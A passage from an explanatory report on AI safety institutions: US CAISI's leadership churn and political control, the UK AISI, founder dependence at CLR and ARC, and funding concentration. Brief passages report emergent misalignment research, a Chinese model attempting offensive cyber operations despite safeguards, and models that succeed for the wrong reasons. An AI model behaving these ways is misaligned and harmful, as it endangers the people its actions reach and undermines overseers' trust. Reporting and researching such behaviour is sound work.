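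The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as putting the center into law and authorizing its funding, though Congress would still have to provide that money in a separate act. The bill would make the center much harder to abolish by announcement alone. Unless it also included rules on appointments and publication, it would do little about the events of 2026.

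### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, then forced him out four days into the job. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Straight Arrow News reports in *Third AI leader out in a year* that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

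Burns's recent work for Anthropic was a reasonable argument against letting him oversee tests of its models. But officials presumably knew about that work when they hired him, and he could have recused himself from those tests. If the feud was the real reason, a dispute with one company determined who would oversee the testing of every company's models.

The administration then appointed Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. He left in July after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites public reporting that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, and asks why. The center still had no permanent director in November.

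Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and an acting head is usually in a weak position to refuse instructions from the White House. The center has lost other senior people, including Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

### What the center may publish

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the center new models to test before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Hindustan Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told the center to remove it while they finished an executive order.

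Trump signed that order on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Shortly afterwards, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Some of their colleagues objected that the order seemed to assign work the center was already doing to a new group. The center continued to test models privately.

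Despite the halt, the center published assessments of two Chinese models in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report released on 8 July, rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of an American model released in February. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Either officials had relaxed the halt by then or it had never covered Chinese models.

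In August, Khanna also complained of something narrower than a total halt, writing that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's own AI Action Plan had called for the center to publish such findings "as appropriate". The omission is odd, because an administration competing with China would seem to have good reason to publicize them.

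Security is a good reason to keep some results private, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into computers could help criminals choose one. But the center can publish results without the dangerous details, as it presumably did with the Chinese models. If it publishes only on foreign models, Americans will learn about the weaknesses of their own companies' products mainly from those companies and the evaluators they invite.

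### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026, two former government officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official told The Information that about six months before, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross already had a say in running the center when he helped stop its publications.

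The center never had much legal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division. Its director answers to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. But the center did have some distance from the White House, and NIST, as a civilian standards agency, is used to sharing its results with outside researchers.

Critics see the new arrangement as political control and fear that officials will alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organization, also argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. His point about secrecy has since gained some support. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*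 reports that Cairncross's office declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the voluntary testing system, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

Others think the center could gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring its leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. This is plausible, because the center had little power in its old position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. A White House memorandum in June did not mention the center in a section on threats from AI.

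Both readings could be right, since the center might have more say in the president's decisions while telling the public less. So far there is better evidence of control, because a director has been dismissed and reports have been held back, while the extra influence and money are still only hopes. A permanent director with a strong technical reputation would be some evidence for the second reading, and a published assessment that embarrassed a large American company would be better evidence.

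Congress may also give the center's main job to another agency. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require testing of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but companies would submit their models to the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and companies could release a model if the government missed its deadline. Mandatory testing would address Transformer's complaint, but the center could have much less to do, even if it kept its name and staff.

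OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the center. OpenAI's officials have worked with the center for years and may sincerely admire it. But the company would also have a commercial reason to prefer testing by a small civilian body that can't block a release over testing by an intelligence agency that can.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also began in 2023, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, and became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

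Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also gave it a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for anyone who wanted it to study how AI systems treat people unfairly, but less of a loss for people worried about catastrophes, because their subjects mostly fit under "security" as well as "safety". In July 2025, for example, the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

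UK AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which would make it roughly $80 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and still publishes detailed results. In July 2026 it reported how two leading Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed on hacking tests. Some tests measured particular skills at four levels of difficulty, while others required a model to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help.

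Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced in May 2026 that he was leaving. His departure is a reason to watch the institute's alignment research, but it is weak evidence that the government has changed course. Any institute that employs people AI companies want to hire will lose some of them, and this one was still publishing two months later.

### Why did the two diverge?

| | United States | United Kingdom |
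|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A center within NIST; a bill to put it into law is pending | Part of a ministry; no law of its own |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Hiring | Struggles to compete with private salaries | Pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants |
| Political support | Founded under Biden, then reshaped and contested under Trump | Founded by Conservatives and kept by Labour |

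Neither the institutes' legal basis nor their new names explain much of the difference between them. The legal basis is weak in both countries, and both governments dropped "safety" from the name within four months of each other and then emphasized security.

Money probably made a large difference to the institutes' stability. A well-paid team of a hundred can lose its chief scientist and continue, but a small center that pays poorly may depend on a handful of people. A larger budget also makes an institute more useful to its government, which then has a better reason to protect it. But budgets partly reflect political support, so the effects of money and political support are hard to separate.

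Trump's officials may have been more willing to change the institute in 2025 because their opponents had created it. That explains less about 2026, when the officials fighting over the center all worked for the same president. By then, models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and whoever controlled the testing might influence when some of the world's most valuable companies released their products. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned that too much testing would slow the industry.

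The British institute may be stable partly because it has little power. It cannot stop a release, and most of the companies whose models it tests are American, so few people in London have as much reason to fight over it as people in Washington have to fight over the American institute. British ministers could still do everything that the American administration has done.

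## How much does an organization depend on its founder?

A government institute can replace its head and expect the same civil servants to go on testing models. A research charity of ten people may find a change of leader much harder, because its founder often chose the research, persuaded the donors and hired the staff. Still, the safety organizations with the best-documented changes of leader all survived them. The Center on Long-Term Risk lost its executive director and then one of his two successors, but was still hiring in 2026. The Alignment Research Center said it made unusually fast progress while its founder worked for the government, though he never entirely left the organization.

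### Four kinds of dependence

An organization may depend on its founder because its research agenda is based on the founder's theory, its donors trust the founder personally, its staff wait for the founder to make decisions, or its reputation comes from the founder's. It can have any of these problems without the others.

If an organization's research agenda is its founder's theory, staff can usually finish the problems they already have after the founder leaves, but they will have more trouble choosing the next problem or recognizing that the theory has failed. An early sign of this dependence is that nobody else can explain the agenda in a form the founder accepts. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, describes this in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Soon after arriving, he volunteered to write public explanations of ARC's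 plans, but he could not describe them in a way that sounded right to Paul Christiano, the founder, and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture. He kept putting the work off for that reason and published only after he had quit.

Donors who trust the founder personally probably won't ask for their money back when the founder leaves. They are more likely to let the current grant run out and not renew it, so a charity with a year of reserves may not discover the problem for many months. Before the founder leaves, the warning sign is that the main donors have never had a serious conversation with anyone else on the staff.

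When decisions wait for the founder, an organization loses candidates to other jobs and finished papers sit unread, even while the founder is still there. If the founder suddenly can't work, the delays become an emergency. This happened at the Future of Humanity Institute when Oxford suspended Nick Bostrom and would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. An organization can check how much it depends on its founder by counting the decisions its staff made during the founder's last holiday.

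A founder's reputation helps an organization attract recruits and press coverage easily, but the organization also suffers if the founder is caught in a scandal or takes an awkward new job. If applicants and journalists all mention the founder but few mention the research, the organization probably has little reputation of its own.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, tries to prevent s-risks, which are outcomes involving suffering on a vast scale. It began in 2013 as a volunteer project, later operated as part of a Swiss charity, and became independent at the end of 2021. Jesse Clifton, who stepped down as executive director in January 2025, was not its founder, so his departure is a test of how much a small organization depends on a leader who didn't start it.

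CLR divided his job between Tristan Cook, as managing director, and Mia Taylor, as interim research director. Six months later, Taylor (2025) announced in *Summer Update 2025* that she would leave at the end of August for Forethought, another research organization. She expected to do more good by working on other priorities, largely because she did not share CLR's ethical views, which give special weight to reducing suffering. Cook stayed, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research.

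CLR's agenda changed rather more than its word "clarified" suggests. In the summer of 2025, its conceptual researchers were mainly working on "strategic readiness", finding ways to tell whether an attempt to reduce s-risks would backfire. By the end of the year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), they were focusing on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave none of the parties worse off. Strategic readiness work now supported the other research. CLR made these changes openly and in pursuit of the same mission, so they amount to a small pivot.

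The empirical research was steadier. CLR studied how training can give a language model a harmful "persona", or stable character. It contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment. This happens when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on this work.

The departures seem to have mainly reduced the capacity of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR reports that losing staff in 2024 and 2025 significantly affected its community building, which it cut back to the essentials. For 2026 it hoped to hire one to three empirical researchers, another researcher for strategic readiness and a community coordinator. It asked donors for $400,000 to pay for these hires and keep twelve months of reserves. By mid-2026 it had announced one new team member, while another researcher was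 on a sabbatical that might become permanent. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes the bargaining research as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity".

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began having money problems before Clifton left. Its *Transparency* page attributes a much smaller budget in 2023 to a funding shortfall. CLR still lists several institutional donors, and in summer 2026 it had eight research fellows, twice as many as the year before. It was also running a four-week online course, partly to find people to hire for the bargaining research.

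Replacing Clifton may have been hard mainly because few qualified researchers share CLR's ethics. Taylor could lead the research, and CLR credits her with substantial progress on two new agendas, but she did not agree with its purpose closely enough to stay. A charity with a broader mission would have had more candidates.

### The Alignment Research Center without its founder

Christiano founded ARC in 2021 and left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. ARC's theoretical work rested on the idea that any surprising fact about a neural network has an explanation, and that a computer might be able to find and use that explanation even if no person could understand it.

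The theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept publishing. In October 2024 ARC researcher Jacob Hilton wrote *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, which explains how the group's research problems fit together. In 2025 the group adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average behaviour by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

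The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates why this could help. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get a chance of one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Running the system until a catastrophe happened would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples.

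The post's author, who first interned at ARC in 2022, called its progress in 2025 the fastest since then. That is an insider's opinion, but some results support it. By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched random sampling on several mathematical problems, and in 2026 it reported one that beat sampling on simple networks with random weights. It still could not fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and real AI models are trained networks with up to trillions of parameters.

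Paul Christiano's return makes all this weaker evidence that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could do without him. ARC also credits him as a collaborator on one of the projects it published before he returned. When Matolcsi criticized the agenda in 2025, an ARC researcher took several of the objections seriously but added that "Paul still seems to think we can resolve all of these issues". The researcher gave other reasons for continuing, but the founder's confidence was evidently still one of them.

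Christiano came back as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Hilton remained as vice-president of research. Christiano gave much firmer answers to Matolcsi's criticisms than ARC had before, and wrote that ARC had not had a clear view on one of them in 2025. For example, ARC once thought it might have to accept some facts without explaining them, such as how much a queen is worth in chess, but it now thinks it must explain everything about a purely computational system. The group may have needed its founder to settle such questions, although Christiano also says that the plan had become much more concrete over the previous year, when his colleagues were doing most of the work.

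On paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now depends on Christiano more than ever. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who was also its executive director, its president and one of its three board members. He also had a new seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and when he returned to ARC he was still working one day a week for the government's testing center.

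### GovAI after Allan Dafoe

GovAI had the most successful succession of the three, growing to about 40 full-time staff under Ben Garfinkel. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, stayed on the board until 2024, so donors could see that he supported Garfinkel, who made the daily decisions.

GovAI's agenda was also easier to hand over, because most research on AI governance doesn't depend on Dafoe's own theories. Demand for this research rose quickly after he left, which would have helped almost any successor. MIRI changed its chief executive in 2023 but kept the two men whose judgment had long determined its research, so it has not yet been tested in the same way.

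### Founders of start-ups

Business researchers have studied far more successions than have occurred in AI safety. In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Noam Wasserman examined 202 Internet firms using event-history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time and after other events. He found that founders were much more likely to be replaced as CEO after the firm finished developing its product, and again after each round of outside investment. In the STVP talk *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), he notes that founders celebrate these milestones.

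Later evidence supports only part of this. *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering* found that companies that had raised more rounds of financing were less likely to have founders in executive posts, but that faster sales growth had no such effect. It also found that companies whose top managers had more specialized technical knowledge were more likely to keep a founder as chief executive.

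Wasserman (2017) studied more than 6,000 private companies and found significantly lower valuations where the founder still controlled the board or was still chief executive, especially among companies at least three years old. This doesn't prove that founders lowered the valuations, because promising companies can attract investors who insist on control, while founders of weak companies may stay in charge because nobody else wants to take over.

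These findings transfer poorly to a ten-person research charity. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* reports that firms backed by venture capital replace their founders at markedly higher rates than firms that outside investors don't control. Foundations don't usually get shares or votes for their grants, and a charity's founder often picked the board. So a research founder who is bad at managing growth could stay for many years, when investors would have removed the same person from a company. The idea that growth calls for different skills probably does transfer. Bostrom, for example, ran an institute of forty in much the same way as a group of four philosophers. The findings are more directly relevant to safety companies with investors, such as Apollo Research.

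### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Academic science is closer to the work of a research charity. Sudden deaths are also a cleaner test than resignations, since a founder may resign because the work is going badly. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average after the death and did not recover. The effect depended more on how close their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place.

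If nine researchers each become 8% less productive after their founder dies, the group loses the work of about 0.7 of a researcher in addition to the founder's own, which it could survive. But most of the scientists in the study kept their jobs, laboratories and grants. Staff at a small charity might lose the person who raised the money for their salaries as well as a collaborator, so the harm could be much greater than in the study. A group that works on a single theory would also be at the worse end of the range, because everyone's topic is close to the founder's.

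A second study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died. Their collaborators published less in those subfields afterwards, while other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading figures while they were alive.

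A founder's departure can hurt an organization but help its field. The benefit to the field may be smaller in AI safety, because so few outsiders work on some research agendas that nobody is ready to take them up. ARC has been trying to find outside researchers by giving parts of its work to academics in other fields and running a public contest to improve its estimation methods. If that succeeds, work on its theory could continue without Christiano's leadership and even without ARC.

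### The case for depending on a founder

A committee might never have started ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and says the safety community undervalues this kind of work. Careful grantmakers who agreed with his estimate might well vote for something more likely to work. Yet if the field backed ten such projects and their chances were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one would succeed. A new field also has few agreed standards for judging an unusual idea, so it may have to rely on an individual's judgment.

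Founders can also abandon a project quickly. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, he and his colleagues have a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. A committee that had defended the project to its donors might take longer to admit the failure.

The person estimating a plan's odds is usually the person who invented the theory behind it. Matolcsi understood that people at ARC generally gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of success. After fifteen months there, he thought its chances were much lower. Neither side can prove its estimate, but a founder may never hear the lower one if their staff, board and donors all defer to them.

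### A second executive, a board and a written agenda

The best remedies let the founder keep choosing the research but make everything else less dependent on the founder. When Christiano returned to ARC, he advertised for a chief of staff to manage everything except research direction, including hiring, operations and some of the fundraising. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has appointed a chief operating officer who, it says, will guide its strategy and build long-term relationships with donors. Such a person can keep decisions moving and give donors someone else to trust, at least if the founder really delegates. If a chief of staff must ask the founder about each job offer, the extra step only slows hiring.

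CLR's experience supports dividing the leadership. When Taylor left, Cook already knew the donors, the staff and the accounts, so CLR did not have to find an entirely new leader twice in one year. The arrangement costs a second senior salary, which is a lot for a group of ten.

An active board is most useful during a succession. CLR's board worked with its managers on research priorities and leadership in the weeks before Taylor left, when a charity with a passive board might have drifted. ARC's board could in principle overrule Christiano by two votes to one. But directors who meet a few times a year can't easily tell whether a difficult mathematical theory is failing, so they may have to judge the founder's work from the founder's own account of it.

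A written agenda helps with that, especially if someone other than the founder writes it. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in 2026 because the descriptions from 2024 and 2025 no longer covered much of what the group considered central. ARC hopes for a tool that would detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but Winer admits that he can't begin to explain how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. A director or donor who reads this can ask Christiano about that gap at the next meeting.

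## What happens when one funder pays for most of the work?

A charity that loses its main funder may find that nobody else can afford to take over. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) supplied roughly 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, and will probably supply more than half in 2026. The organizations it backs can get large grants that last for years, but those it turns down have few alternatives, because most other donors are far smaller and some wait to see what their peers decide. Two nonprofits, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy, closed for lack of money in 2025, even though Open Philanthropy more than doubled its giving to the field that year.

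### Who pays for the research?

The best public estimates are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, which runs a platform for small public grants, compiles the bulletin from databases, announcements and job advertisements, and many of the figures are guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
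| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
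| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and nearly all government money. Coefficient's share for 2025 is about the same whichever count is used. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Using that figure instead of Manifund's makes the share 69%.

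The forecast for 2026 is less certain. Coefficient says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. But the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation relies partly on grants the foundation said in June it was finalizing, and it had not published a list of them by 1 November. If none of its money arrives this year, Coefficient's share will be 62%.

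Some of the other funders also distribute money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and is providing $29 million of the $63 million that it recommended in its main round. He also funds Lightcone Commons, a new platform that evaluates applications for several donors at once. BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants to people entering the field, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. A researcher with grants from three of these organizations may therefore be getting most of that money from one couple.

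### Measuring concentration

A simple way to measure funder concentration is to square each funder's share of an organization's income and add up the results:

concentration = (first share)² + (second share)² + (third share)² + ...

One measure of funding concentration is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of an organization's income. Economists use the same sum to study how far a few firms dominate a market. An organization with one funder scores 1, and one with ten equal funders scores 0.1. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so a dozen tiny donations barely lower the score of a charity that gets 90% of its money from one funder.

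Between 2005 and 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute got 60% of its funding from the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg lists another 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. If the private donors count as one funder, the institute's score is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, the same as an organization with about 2.3 equal funders. If there were ten private donors who gave equal amounts, the score would only fall to 0.40.

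The choice of period matters more. Amlin paid its £900,000 between 2013 and 2016, and until 2012 the Martin School had provided most of the money in Sandberg's breakdown, which leaves out the European Union's research grant. The 0.44 figure therefore probably understates how much the institute depended on one source in most of those early years. Open Philanthropy later made two large awards worth more than three times everything Sandberg lists for 2005 to 2016, but much of that money stayed unspent because the host, rather than the funder, obstructed its use.

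The same calculation can be applied to a whole field. On Manifund's figures, AI safety philanthropy scored 0.54 in 2025 and will score about 0.33 in 2026, like going from two equal funders to three. But a lower score isn't good in itself. If Open Philanthropy had given nothing in 2025, the score would have dropped to 0.25, but the field would have had 72% less money.

### When does a second funder help?

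A director also can't tell from the score whether one funder would step in if another left. If a charity's only funder has a 90% chance of renewing its grant each year, the charity's chance of getting through five yearly decisions is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

If the charity finds a second funder who is just as likely to renew, decides independently, and could pay for everything alone, it loses its budget only when both refuse in the same year. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the charity's chance of lasting five years rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

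This works only if the second funder decides independently. If they always copy the first funder, the charity is back at 59%, even though it has two funders. The table also includes a second funder who copies the first funder's decision half the time and decides independently otherwise.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the budget in a year | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 59% |
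| Two independent funders, either able to pay for everything | 1% | 95% |
| The same, but the second copies the first half the time | 5.5% | 75% |
| The same, but the second always copies the first | 10% | 59% |
| Two independent funders who each pay half and can't pay more | 19% | 35% |

In the last row, the charity needs both grants, so it would have been safer with one funder. A real charity in this position might survive by laying off half its staff, but a small one may not be able to operate at half its size.

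Matching gifts can push an organization towards that last row. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its best grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. If a grantee keeps to such a limit, each dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. The same limit makes losses worse. If a charity takes $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from everyone else, and the others cut their gifts by $400,000, its budget may fall by $800,000. Conditions that donors place on one another have a similar effect. When Lightcone Commons launched, Tallinn's $10 million for the first round depended on other funders giving another $10 million.

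The 95% figure also assumes that a funder who refuses one year may return the next. If every refusal is permanent, two independent funders give the charity an 83% chance of lasting five years. That is only slightly better than the 81% chance it would have with one funder who makes three-year grants, since it would then need just two approvals, one now and one in three years, each with a 90% chance. So a director who can't find a second donor should at least ask the first for a longer grant.

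### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A major funder's collapse can threaten all its grantees at once, as the FTX Future Fund's did in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the FTX exchange had started the fund that February, planning to give away at least $100 million in its first year. By September it had promised about $160 million across all its causes, including AI safety. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

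If one charity in ten loses its funder in an ordinary year, the remaining donors can consider each case. After FTX collapsed, grantees from across the field applied to the remaining donors within weeks, and a sound project could fail because the donors ran out of money before reaching it. There seems to be no public total for the AI safety grants that went unpaid.

Organizations that had already received FTX's money also risked losing it, because the lawyers running the bankruptcy tried to recover gifts to repay the exchange's customers and other creditors. Effective Ventures, then GovAI's fiscal sponsor, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant. The lawyers also investigated $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety.

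A demand for repayment can do more damage than a refusal to renew a grant. Suppose a charity received $1 million from FTX, spent $700,000 of it on salaries, and has the remaining $300,000 plus $500,000 from other donors. If it has to return the whole grant, it owes $200,000 more than the $800,000 it has, and the directors would have to close it even if every other donor kept giving.

### Waiting for another donor's decision

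AI Safety Support helped people enter the field, with a newsletter, free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship for small projects. It ran out of money while waiting to hear from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Its director then announced an indefinite pause.

A few weeks earlier, the director had spoken to a wealthy individual who could have paid for a full year. According to the director, this donor hesitated mainly because the fund had not decided, assuming that the fund had money and must therefore know of some problem. A few days after announcing the pause, the director learned that the fund was short of money. The fund would already have rejected the application if it had thought the project below its usual standard, so the delay that worried the donor was, if anything, a mildly good sign.

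Here the second funder followed what it mistakenly thought was the first funder's decision. The first funder could have prevented this by including one sentence about its own finances in its message to applicants, which the director would have shown to the second funder.

A grant might only have postponed the closure. The director was burnt out and said that, even with full funding, they would not have wanted to still be running the project when it next needed money. The charity behind the project continued to support other projects.

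According to Manifund, the fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and is looking for more. Coefficient has meanwhile handed its own grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with money to support them. Newcomers can still apply for funding, but more of them now depend indirectly on Coefficient.

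### Arkose and the Center for AI Policy

Arkose introduced experienced machine-learning researchers to AI safety through one-to-one calls. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. In its last year it applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work, and to several minor ones. Most gave little or no explanation for refusing. Arkose guessed that funders feared a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off AI safety.

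Arkose's results were encouraging but not conclusive. It reports that 78% of the people who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of participants gave feedback, so about 40% are known to have said this, and they said it right after the call. One reader asked whether Arkose had tracked their later careers or papers, which would have been much better evidence. A funder could reasonably have refused because the evidence was weak, and Arkose could perhaps have fixed the problem if somebody had pointed it out. With little money left and few clues about what was wrong, Arkose decided not to redesign its work to please funders.

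The Center for AI Policy lobbied the United States Congress for strict safety laws. In May 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a published appeal that employing ten people cost at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month. He said the Center had about $150,000 in cash, enough to last until the end of the month.

A year earlier, raising money had been easy. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary took one hour. In 2025 the center's income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the writer Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, all declined to give. Of the remaining possible donors, one would not announce its grants until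 June and another would probably not pay before September.

Soon afterwards, Kraus announced in the center's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the center was closing after two years for lack of funding. He left open a small chance that new donations would revive it.

Green-Lowe says none of the funders offered a specific criticism of the center's work. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard from third parties that the center was not worth funding. The funders have apparently not published fuller reasons. The remark about third parties suggests that some of the eight refusals were not independent, since several funders may have asked the same two or three acquaintances.

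Yet funders who judge independently will also agree if an organization has obvious weaknesses. A former employee later wrote that people familiar with the funders mostly blamed the center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and two of the founding team left early. The employee also thought that funders demanded more of lobbying groups than of research groups. Both explanations can be true, and a research group with the same management problems might have got another year to solve them.

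A shortage of money in the field doesn't explain either closure. The Center for AI Policy's annual budget was less than 0.5% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2025. The funders could easily have saved it but chose not to. They may well have been right, but an organization that disagrees with such a decision has almost nobody to appeal to.

### How a funder steers without instructions

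Every donor has subjects and people they would rather not support. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it sometimes finds excellent projects that Good Ventures declines to fund. For example, it says some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but be a poor fit for Good Ventures. A small donor's preferences could go unnoticed, but when a donor provides most of a field's money, its preferences affect what people propose.

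A hypothetical policy institute in Washington gets 70% of its income from one foundation. Its director is considering a joint campaign with a conservative religious group that also worries about AI. Nobody at the foundation has forbidden this, but the director remembers that a similar proposal from another charity was politely refused, and the renewal decision is four months away. Asking in advance might make the foundation doubt the director's judgment. So the institute writes another report on export controls, which is also worth doing. After three such choices, its agenda closely matches the foundation's preferences, though the foundation's staff sincerely believe they have never interfered.

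Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts that a grantee that depends on one funder will tend to adopt that funder's agenda. This is hard to prove in a particular case, because the two may have agreed from the start, which is probably how they found each other. Asking directors which projects they considered but never submitted would be more informative than comparing agendas. Arkose considered changing its work to attract funders and rejected the idea, so at least some grantees think about the matter.

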